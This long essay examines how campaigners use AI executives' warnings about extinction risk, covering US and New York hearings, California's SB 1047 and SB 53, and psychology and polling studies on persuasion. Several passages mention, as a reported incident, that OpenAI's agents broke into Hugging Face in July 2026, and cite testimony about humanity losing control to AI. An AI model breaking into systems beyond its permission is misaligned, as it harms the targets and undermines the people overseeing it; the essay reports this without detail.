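Altman was much more definite about policy. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain capability threshold. When Blumenthal proposed independent laboratories to test AI models, Altman called it "a great idea".

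Blumenthal returned to Altman's fears on 17 September 2024, at a hearing with former employees of AI companies. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), he complained that companies were rushing products to market despite "those self-professed fears of Sam Altman and others". This is the argument from recklessness, but Blumenthal slightly weakened it by recalling Altman's worst fear as being that AI could cause significant harm. Altman had said that "we" might cause it, which puts the responsibility on the industry.

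Blumenthal was promoting a framework he had drafted with Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican. It included licences for companies doing high-risk work, an independent oversight body and legal liability for harm. Between them, the two senators accepted the executives' warnings of danger but doubted their claims about benefits. Hawley responded to Blumenthal by warning that the executives had given the subcommittee "all kinds of rosy predictions" and always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying.

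### California's safety bills

Altman's critics made more use of his policy proposals than of his fears. In August 2024 two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047. The bill would have required safety tests and risk assessments for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI opposed it. Saunders and Kokotajlo cited Altman's testimony to Congress in favour of regulation and wrote that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it" (Business Insider). They added that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith" (Fortune, 2024). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with this "mischaracterization" of its position.

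A person can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, so the charge depends on how closely SB 1047 resembled what Altman had proposed. The bill was milder in that it contained no licensing regime, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, whereas Altman had suggested licences. It was stricter in that it would have made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, which Altman had not proposed in his opening statement.

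OpenAI could also say that Sam Altman had been talking to Congress about national rules. Saunders and Kokotajlo countered that argument by quoting Anthropic's worry that "Congressional action will not occur in the necessary window of time".

The two men had a stronger argument when they cited the companies' promises. Developers, including OpenAI, had already agreed to most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The two men argued that the bill's main change was to make companies show the public that they were keeping these commitments. Bengio (2024) also cited the commitments in an article supporting the bill. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* welcomed the safety tests that developers were already running and said, "we do not think that it should be optional."

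A company that opposes a bill requiring tests it has already promised to run has to explain why. It can no longer argue that the tests themselves are unreasonable. It may still have a decent argument against making them law, since a law brings penalties and fixed definitions, whereas the company can revise a promise as the technology changes.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also addressed the fear that developers would leave California, writing that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and nothing had come of it. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if regulation went too far, but he took it back two days later, according to CIO Dive. Critics could compare this prediction with what happened, unlike a p(doom).

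Politicians now expect the pattern that Saunders and Kokotajlo described. Blumenthal told his September 2024 hearing that technology companies always say "we're in favor of regulation, just not that regulation". Two years later a member of the New York Assembly complained of "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

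Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener claimed that the debate had at least forced the major laboratories "to get specific" about the protections they could offer. He then used the companies' promises to argue for his next bill, SB 53. According to a later California State Senate release, SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. That partly answers the excuse of competition, because companies that keep expensive promises no longer lose out to rivals that break them.

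Other supporters of SB 53 cited Governor Newsom's own advisers rather than Altman. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, the AI advocacy group Encode organised the *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which matched parts of the bill to recommendations in a report by an expert working group that Newsom had convened. His advisers' conclusions probably mattered more to him than anything Altman had said. He signed the bill five days after the letter.

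### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the Council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, received a subpoena but did not attend, so nobody was there to answer questions about Musk's stated odds of catastrophe.

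Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic the month before had prompted public discussion of p(doom), told the Council he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". He said this could end in extinction, but gave no odds for that outcome.

Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know, and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called the response "flippant at best" and concluded that no company there could quantify the risk.

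Dwyer then told Menin something more useful than a number, that "we" should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that humans can keep them under control. This is close to the version of the industrial-risk argument that needs no percentage, and it came from a company that campaigners use the argument against. Menin could have asked whether OpenAI had made such a case for the models it was training, and whether anyone outside the company had examined it. Those questions would have been pointed because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than three months earlier.

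Dwyer's answer also combines uncomfortably with what other people in the industry have said.

1. Even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable.
2. The chance is well above 1 per cent.
3. Therefore companies should not go ahead until they have reduced it.

Dwyer supplied the first premise, and Amodei supplied the second with his estimate of 25 per cent. OpenAI can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the estimate of a rival's chief executive. Anthropic may find that harder, because Amodei is its own chief executive. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the companies on the panel said risks of catastrophe were not acceptable. If he means all four companies, Anthropic has also endorsed something like the first premise under oath.

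Menin was more effective when she quoted a remark by Altman that gave no odds. He had told Politico, in an interview published the day before, that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". She asked the companies why the public should accept that trade. "Some bad things" may not include a catastrophe, but her question was about consent, which needs an answer even when the risk is small. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable and that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit, but she did not say who should decide.

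The Council was considering ten AI bills, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, including proposals for a "kill switch" and a share of fines for whistleblowers. Another proposal would require third-party approval for AI systems in the city. It comes nearest to Dwyer's standard because somebody other than OpenAI would judge whether the company's case was strong enough. But it would apply to systems in use in New York, while Dwyer was talking about whether to train a model at all.

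## Experiments on speakers who testify against their own interest

Campaigners who quote AI executives expect audiences to trust a warning more when it seems to hurt the person who gives it. Psychologists have tested this since at least the 1940s, with criminals, politicians and students as the speakers. Most studies found that people believe a speaker who argues against his own side more readily than one who argues for it. The evidence that they believe him more than a neutral speaker is much weaker, and in one study the effect faded within a week.

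### The criminal who wanted stronger prosecutors

In the best-known experiment, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that prosecutors should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less, which would have suited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. This is encouraging for campaigners because it suggests that a listener who dislikes technology billionaires might still believe one who seems to be speaking against his own interest.

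Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied how audiences decide that a speaker is biased. In their experiment, as described in Wood's *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of immediate, expensive changes to the company's waste disposal. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. His audience was either company workers or people who wanted a clean river.

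The researchers distinguished two kinds of suspicion. Listeners who suspect a *knowledge bias* think the speaker's background has distorted his beliefs, while those who suspect a *reporting bias* think he is telling the crowd what it wants to hear. Participants considered the lawyer with the environmental past sincere, but he persuaded them less than the one from industry. They considered a lawyer who agreed with his crowd insincere, and he also persuaded them less. In theory, listeners who cannot attribute a speech to the speaker's past or his crowd should conclude that the facts led him to it. But when the researchers asked how much the facts had influenced the lawyer, participants' answers did not differ in this way.

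Critics who call the warnings marketing are accusing AI executives of a reporting bias. A knowledge bias is just as awkward for campaigners, and listeners can suspect one without doubting the executives' sincerity. For example, a listener who knows that Altman was worried before he ran OpenAI may attribute his later warnings to his temperament.

Wood then ran her own experiment, which did not go well. She recruited 487 female psychology students and used 288 of them for the main test. They read an interview in which a student called Jim H. came across as strongly for or against freedom of speech. A control group learned nothing about his views on free speech. In a second interview, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the opposite side from the reader. Another 79 students rated how likely he was to take each position on a 15-point scale. They gave 12 to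 the position that matched his views on free speech and 4 to the one that clashed with them.

Readers rated the surprising Jim as less biased and more objective than the predictable one. But the effect on their own opinions was only marginally significant, and neither Jim differed significantly from the Jim with no known views in how much he changed opinions. The thesis is also inconsistent about which Jim was more persuasive. It is the predictable one in the results section and the surprising one in the discussion. One of these must be a mistake, so the experiment is poor evidence for either claim.

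Two of Wood's smaller findings matter for lists of executives' quotations. Readers of the surprising Jim remembered fewer of his arguments than the control group remembered of the arguments it read. If the same is true of AI, someone impressed by Musk's 20 per cent may be unable to explain how AI would annihilate people. Readers also guessed that the surprising Jim's private opinion was closer to the middle than the predictable Jim's. An audience might assume that an executive who warns of disaster is less worried than he sounds, although Jacob Coxon says that executives are more worried in private.

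Wood lists nine earlier studies, including the one with the criminal, in which speakers who defied expectations were generally more persuasive. She also names two that did not produce all the predicted effects. In one, by Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom people had no expectations.

### Reluctant witnesses and neutral ones

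Scholars of argument call testimony against interest "reluctant testimony". Arnold and McCroskey (1967) studied its credibility. Benoit and Kennedy (1999) compared reluctant sources with both biased and objective ones, using a design meant to correct a flaw in earlier research.

One of their examples closely resembles the own-words argument. In the first presidential debate of 1996, Bill Clinton attacked Bob Dole's proposed tax cut by citing Senator Al D'Amato, the co-chairman of Dole's campaign. According to Clinton, even D'Amato said Dole could not pay for the cut without reducing spending on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Clinton also cited 500 economists and nine Nobel laureates, so he was using both reluctant and supposedly objective sources against the plan.

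Benoit and Kennedy found that reluctant and objective sources were both more persuasive than a biased one. People trusted the biased source less and thought of more objections to what it said. Reluctant and objective sources did not differ significantly. The experiment could have missed a small difference, but it gives no support to the idea that a confession is more persuasive than an independent opinion.

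The benefit of quoting an executive depends on whom campaigners would otherwise quote. Someone who distrusts PauseAI will probably treat its own claims as biased, and should find a warning from Altman more persuasive. A warning from a scientist with no product to sell might be just as persuasive, so PauseAI may lose little by quoting Hinton and Russell on its front page instead of executives.

### Republicans on "death panels"

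Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested unlikely speakers on a real political dispute in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015). During the debate over President Obama's health reforms, opponents falsely claimed that "death panels" of officials would decide whether elderly people deserved treatment. In May 2010 Berinsky divided an online sample of Americans into five groups. One read nothing, the second read a news story containing the rumour, and the third read the rumour with a correction from medical and retirement organisations. The last two groups read the same correction with an added quotation, from a Republican senator, John Isakson, in one group and a Democratic congressman, Earl Blumenauer, in the other.

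Berinsky then asked whether the reforms required elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with government officials. Nearly 1,600 people answered. Among those who had read nothing, 50 per cent rejected the rumour, compared with 58 per cent of those who had read the Republican's correction. The other two corrections worked about as well.

The unlikely speaker stood out only among the 876 people who had passed two tests of whether they were reading carefully. MIT News gives the share who rejected the rumour in this group:

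| What they read | Rejected the rumour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 60% |
| Rumour, non-partisan correction and Democrat | 60% |
| Rumour, non-partisan correction and Republican | 69% |

The Republican did best with supporters of both parties, so Democrats were not simply following their own side. But the difference between the Republican and the Democrat was not statistically significant. If the two had been equally effective, a difference at least that large would have appeared about 15 per cent of the time. The quotations also differed in wording, because Berinsky used the two men's real statements. Isakson, the Republican, was contradicting his party but also defending his own work, because he had helped to draft the provisions on end-of-life care.

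About a week later, Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive readers again. The Republican's correction was still the most effective, but the share of its readers who rejected the rumour had fallen by about ten percentage points, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant. In a second experiment that autumn, with 1,000 people, the Republican's correction also lost much of its advantage within a month. The effect of a single advertisement quoting Musk could fade just as quickly.

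Repeating the quotation might make it more persuasive, but then it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the speaker and how much from the repetition. In the second experiment, Berinsky asked some people extra questions that made them reread the rumour, and he reports that repetition alone made it more believable. ControlAI's page repeats the idea that AI could kill everyone many times, so some of its effect may have nothing to do with who is speaking.

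Berinsky also asked whether people supported the health reforms, which is closer to what campaigners care about. Among attentive readers, support in each of the four groups that had read a story did not differ significantly from support in the group that had read nothing. Support was significantly lower after the Democrat's correction than after the Republican's, which suggests that hearing from the expected side can do harm. Still, changing what people believed about a fact did little to change which policy they wanted, and a campaign for a pause has to change both.

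### Executives who warn and keep building

An executive who calls AI deadly but keeps building it looks like a hypocrite, and campaigners who argue that he is reckless want people to condemn him. Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that his openness may protect him. They argue that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. For example, a cheater who condemns cheating implies that he does not cheat, and gets credit for a virtue he lacks.

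The first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* had 619 online participants, who read about wrongs such as doping in a track team and cheating in a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they did not know how that character behaved. In a later study, participants thought less of an illegal music downloader who had condemned downloading than of one who had falsely denied doing it.

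The fourth study matters most for AI executives. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing. In the fifth study, the hypocrites instead confessed to a different wrong of similar seriousness, and participants did not forgive them.

An executive who says that AI might kill everyone, and that his company is building it anyway, resembles the honest hypocrite. Nobody who hears Altman's warnings thinks that OpenAI has stopped building AI. People may therefore condemn him less than an executive who hides the danger or pretends to have stopped. But the honest hypocrites did no better than the people who kept quiet, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a warning would make him more popular than silence would. The fifth study also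 suggests that being frank about extinction risk would not excuse an executive who was hiding something else, such as a failed safety test.

The result is awkward for campaigners, who use the same quotation to make two arguments. The argument from admission requires listeners to find the executive honest, while the argument from recklessness requires them to blame him more because he knew the risk. An audience that is more lenient toward honest people may accept the first argument and resist the second. However, the wrongs in these studies were mostly small, and people may be much less forgiving when the admission is about a risk to their own lives.

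Choi (2022), in *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, used a scenario closer to business and got a result less favorable to executives. In the first of two experiments, 242 online participants read about a company chairman who approves a profitable project that will harm the environment. In some versions he tells his colleagues "I feel guilty about my decision", and in some he approves a similar project two weeks later. Participants rated his hypocrisy at 6.65 out of 7 when he had expressed guilt before approving the second project, and at 3.56 when he had expressed no feelings. When they read only about the first project, his expression of guilt made no significant difference.

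The two sets of results are compatible, because the honest hypocrite admits what he does, whereas people may take the chairman's expression of guilt as a sign that he will change. In Choi's second experiment, the chairman said he felt bad and wanted to apologise and put things right. Before hearing of any further project, 62 per cent of participants expected him to reject similar proposals in future, compared with 28 per cent when he expressed no remorse.

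Amodei's call for slower development gives people a reason to expect restraint from him, while Musk's remark that "we probably shouldn't press" a stop button does not. People may therefore judge Amodei more harshly than Musk if Anthropic speeds up. Warning of danger does not necessarily express guilt, though, so the comparison would fit much better if an AI executive had apologised for a model and then released a stronger one.

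Research on hypocrisy also suggests that candour is a limited defence. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judge hypocrites more severely when they seem competent, because the mismatch between words and deeds then looks deliberate and self-interested. This held even when the competence was unrelated to the hypocrisy. People are unlikely to excuse the head of a frontier AI company by assuming that he did not understand what he was doing.

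O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, in *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, discuss a rival theory that people see hypocrisy whenever someone enjoys moral benefits he has not earned. On that view, an executive could look like a hypocrite without deceiving anyone, if his warnings won him a reputation for responsibility while he carried on as before. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, conclude from the wider research that hypocrites "can—but do not always" look worse than ordinary wrongdoers.

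### When a campaigner does the quoting

A criminal clearly gains from weak prosecutors, so participants in the 1966 experiment could tell which position served his interests. People disagree about what an AI executive gains from a warning. Listeners who think the warning is advertising should find it no more believable than other advertising, so an average result could hide a large effect on trusting listeners and none on suspicious ones.

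Researchers could check this with Wood's method, by asking one group what they expect an executive to say before showing the quotation to another group. After the publicity of autumn 2026, many people may expect Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to warn about AI. If his warning doesn't surprise them, the theory predicts little benefit from quoting him. A warning from Mark Zuckerberg, who has played down the danger, ought to be more persuasive than another from Amodei.

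The other difficulty is that the audience usually gets the executive's words from his opponents. Participants in these experiments also received statements second-hand, from an interview or a news story, so relaying a remark does not in itself ruin the effect. But Berinsky's readers saw Isakson's words in what looked like ordinary journalism, while someone who sees Musk in an advertisement for AI regulation knows that the advertiser chose the clip and may wonder what the clip leaves out.

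She has a good reason to wonder even if every word is accurate. The earlier illustration of Bayes' rule assumed that a sincere believer in the danger has a 50 per cent chance of giving a warning and a non-believer 20 per cent. A campaigner searches through years of interviews for the most alarming sentence, and the longer an executive has talked, the likelier he is to have said something that sounds like a warning. Suppose the campaigner would find one from 90 per cent of believers and 60 per cent of non-believers, some of whom were joking or speaking loosely. For a listener who starts at 50 per cent:

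P(sincere, given a quotation) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

Her confidence that the executive is sincere would rise to 60 per cent, instead of the 71 per cent in the earlier example. Printing the whole passage with a link, as ControlAI often does, would help her spot a joke such as Altman's about the end of the world. She would still not know how many calmer interviews the campaigner had passed over to find that passage.

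## Experiments on messages about AI risk

The closest published test of quoting AI executives' own warnings took place in the summer of 2026. Engagious, a research firm, played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

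For the second round, Engagious dropped the three executives from its message and instead described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

A rewritten script with a real incident was received better than one with three famous names, but Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. The difference therefore can't confidently be attributed to the incident alone. Engagious does not give the number of participants or describe a group that heard neither version. The names may still have been better than nothing, and nobody heard the names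 and the incident together.

The Alliance for Secure AI had put Musk in its Fox News advertisement and left executives out of its MSNBC one. Conservatives' reaction to Engagious's script suggests doing the opposite. But the script named Musk alongside Altman and Amodei, and conservatives might respond better to Musk alone.

Participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch". A campaign for such rules therefore depends little on whether the executives' warnings persuade people. A pause was not among the six, and it is much harder to justify to someone who thinks catastrophe is far-fetched.

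### Quotations with and without names

Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) presented respondents with a warning from Musk in May and named him as the source. Many agreed with the warning, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Campaigners who call executives reckless want people to believe such warnings and distrust the executives who give them. However, some respondents presumably feared AI already, so their agreement does not show that Musk persuaded them.

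*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, showed voters anonymous quotations about AI in random order. The speakers were Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, who advised Donald Trump on AI, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Voters agreed most with the Pope's statement and next most with Hawley's. Because they did not know who was speaking, their answers reflect the appeal of the words rather than trust in the speakers. Showing the same quotations with names to a second sample would have measured the effect of each name.

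### Existential risk against jobs and children

Campaigners also have to decide whether to mention extinction at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages about extinction with messages on other subjects in an online survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

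Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This technique is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times on average across the survey, enough to rank the messages fairly precisely. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another.

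Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" in their abstract. In their detailed results, however, it ranked worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

In discussing the messages, Trippenbach and colleagues mention none that named an executive or gave a percentage. The closest were appeals to consensus, which tell people that others already agree. On jobs and children, these appeals were less effective than messages that stated a risk directly. This weakly suggests that describing a harm may persuade people more than reporting who is worried about it, but an appeal to consensus is different from an admission by someone building the product.

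The survey did not measure whether the messages led people to act, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "mobilization". The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but respondents had no chance to sign anything. The scores are also purely relative. They show how the 18 messages ranked against each other, not how many of them, if any, would move a reader to act.

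Messages about jobs can be compelling without mobilising people. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme may therefore produce fewer letters to politicians than expected from its score.

Because each theme had only three messages, one badly written message could also lower its average. In the mental health theme, a line about a good AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" did very poorly. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Wording may have lowered the score for existential risk too, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the theme did poorly across so many groups.

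Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers with no link to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also point to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. That would explain why the Hugging Face story worked so well in Engagious's second round, since it gave participants an example and a list of worried executives could not.

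The findings favour the approach the Future of Life Institute later took in Protect What's Human. They do not show whether campaigners who have already decided to talk about extinction should quote Musk.

### Do arguments change people's estimates?

The research group AI Impacts tested whether arguments for AI risk change the probabilities people give. It polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. One of the eleven was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

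The researchers first listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, though many of those who lowered them had called the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent gave the same answer. The average rose by only about 1.3 per cent.

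The music argument ranked third from last at raising estimates of extinction risk but third from top for being compelling. Participants can evidently find an argument compelling without concluding that extinction is more likely. This is a reason to be careful with the ratings in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which also depend on what people find compelling.

People changed their estimates more often, in both directions, when they answered with a slider than with buttons or a text box, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. Some of the apparent persuasion in slider polls is therefore imprecise clicking. A control group helps researchers account for this, because its members misplace the slider too.

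Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got much more encouraging results by asking an easier question. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 people each read one of four short texts and then said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. The answers ran from "less" (−1) through "no change" (0) to "much more" (3).

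| Text | Average change in concern | Average change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes goals literally | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Superintelligence explained by analogy | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Story of a gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 2.04 |

Overall, 79 per cent said they had become more concerned and 81 per cent more supportive of regulation, after about three minutes on average. But Wilson did not measure their concern before they read anything, and people are bad at recalling how worried they were a few minutes ago. Participants given an article about human extinction could also easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for. The scale was tilted towards that answer, with three options for more concern and only one for less. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

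The expert text comes closest to the own-words argument. In Wilson's reproduction, it names Musk among the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, alongside scientists and other public figures, and cites a survey in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or another catastrophe. Of the four texts, it ranked second for concern and last for support for regulation. None of the differences between the texts was statistically significant, but with only 25 readers per text, a yes-or-no question would reliably reveal only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

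Wilson also treats an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect on concern. In this analysis, f measures how much concern differed between readers of the four texts. It would be zero if all four texts had raised concern equally, even by a large amount, so it cannot show how much any of them raised it. Measuring that would have required a control group that read something unrelated.

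In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, and Stuart Russell. The fourth, used as a control, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction.

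The experts in Field's survey became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant. They rated Russell's passage the most convincing. Joy is the only one of the three who resembles an executive warning about his own industry, but Field notes that Joy's essay is mostly about technologies other than AI. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. About 90 per cent of the experts Field emailed did not respond, and specialists who have already heard the arguments are probably harder to persuade than the public.

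Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to worry less. The Future of Life Institute (2025) similarly reports that Americans who scored high on knowledge of AI were more likely to see its risks as good reasons not to develop very advanced systems. People who are already worried may read more about the subject, so neither finding shows that teaching people about the risks would worry them.

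A longer argument may shift people's views more than a short text. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the hour-long event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

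After the talk, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares admit that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, though the survey was anonymous. Even so, the response among people who knew little about the subject suggests that campaigns may do better to explain why AI could be dangerous than to rely on the status of the people warning about it.

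### Percentages against plain words

None of these tests gave some people a percentage and others the same warning in plain words. The best indirect evidence comes from the AI Impacts polls, where the argument from expert opinion did worse than every other argument, including the one about music, at raising people's estimates.

One possible reason is that the argument suggested experts put the chance of disaster at about 5 per cent. Before reading it, participants gave a median estimate of 11 per cent and a mean of 24 per cent. Most of them therefore learned that experts were less worried than they were, which could reasonably lead them to lower their estimates.

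Suppose that everyone moves a tenth of the way from their own estimate to the quoted figure, q. The average would then change by:

change in average = 0.1 × (q − 24)

Quoting 5 per cent would lower the average estimate by 1.9 percentage points. Musk's 20 per cent would lower it by 0.4 points, and Amodei's 25 per cent would raise it by 0.1. The median person's estimate would rise from 11 per cent to 11.9 after hearing Musk's figure and to 12.4 after hearing Amodei's. A quotation could therefore raise most people's estimates while barely changing the average, because the minority whose estimates were above the quoted figure would lower them.

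Listeners may ignore the number and notice only that the head of an AI company is frightened. A figure such as 20 per cent may also shock someone who had never thought about the odds of extinction. But a percentage may not always be stronger than "AI could kill everyone", because a listener who is already worried may put the risk higher than the quoted figure.

Wilson's expert text also used the 5 per cent figure, yet 80 per cent of its readers said they had become more concerned. The texts differed, but much of the contrast with the AI Impacts result is probably due to how the researchers measured change, since a person can feel more concerned after reading about worried experts and still write down a lower probability.

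### Objections that an executive's name does not answer

After the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its extinction statement in May 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with it and why. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorises the reasons given by the 31.2 per cent who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

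The most common objection, from 36 per cent of them, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Readers could object to ControlAI's headline about a risk "on par with nuclear war" for the same reason. Altman's remark that AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity contradicts these people, but his opinion is the only reason it gives them to rank AI above climate change.

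Another 23.4 per cent did not believe that AI would cause extinction. An executive's warning is most likely to help persuade this group, since it shows them that someone who knows the technology disagrees. It would help less with those who accepted that AI was dangerous but thought the danger came from misuse by governments or companies.

A further 21.6 per cent said that AI was not a threat yet. A p(doom) addresses this objection only if it comes with a timeframe, such as Musk's five to ten years or Hubinger's "within the next decade". Campaigners who cut the timeframe from a quotation may therefore be removing the part these people most need to hear. The respondents were writing in 2023, when one of them pointed out that Siri still garbled his text messages. The Hugging Face incident has probably weakened this objection more than any quotation could.

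About 9 per cent thought that people would always control AI because people program it, and 5 per cent thought that it could not do harm without feelings, intelligence or a will of its own. Quoting Musk's odds does not explain how a machine could escape control. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet to align superintelligence is more relevant, but listeners who think computers do only what they are programmed to do will need the problem explained first. Another 9 per cent mentioned AI's benefits, and they could cite Musk's 80 per cent chance of prosperity.

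None of the recurring objections was about the statement's signatories. Rethink Priorities prints the wording without their names, so respondents had no particular reason to mention them. Adding Altman's name might persuade some respondents to defer to him, but it could also lead others to object that he is advertising.

### How to test a quotation properly

None of these studies isolates the effect of quoting an executive's odds. Campaign groups often keep their message tests private, so someone may have run a suitable experiment without publishing it.

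A proper test has to keep the warning the same while changing the speaker. Researchers should not put invented words in Musk's mouth, but they do not need to. Musk and Geoffrey Hinton have both given 10 to 20 per cent as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, so researchers could truthfully attribute the same range to either man. They would have to leave out the time spans, which differ. At least seven randomly assigned groups would be necessary:

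| Group | Speaker | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None; an unrelated text of the same length |
| 2 | Unnamed | AI could wipe out humanity |
| 3 | Unnamed | 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity |
| 4 | Hinton | AI could wipe out humanity |
| 5 | Hinton | 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity |
| 6 | Musk | AI could wipe out humanity |
| 7 | Musk | 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity |

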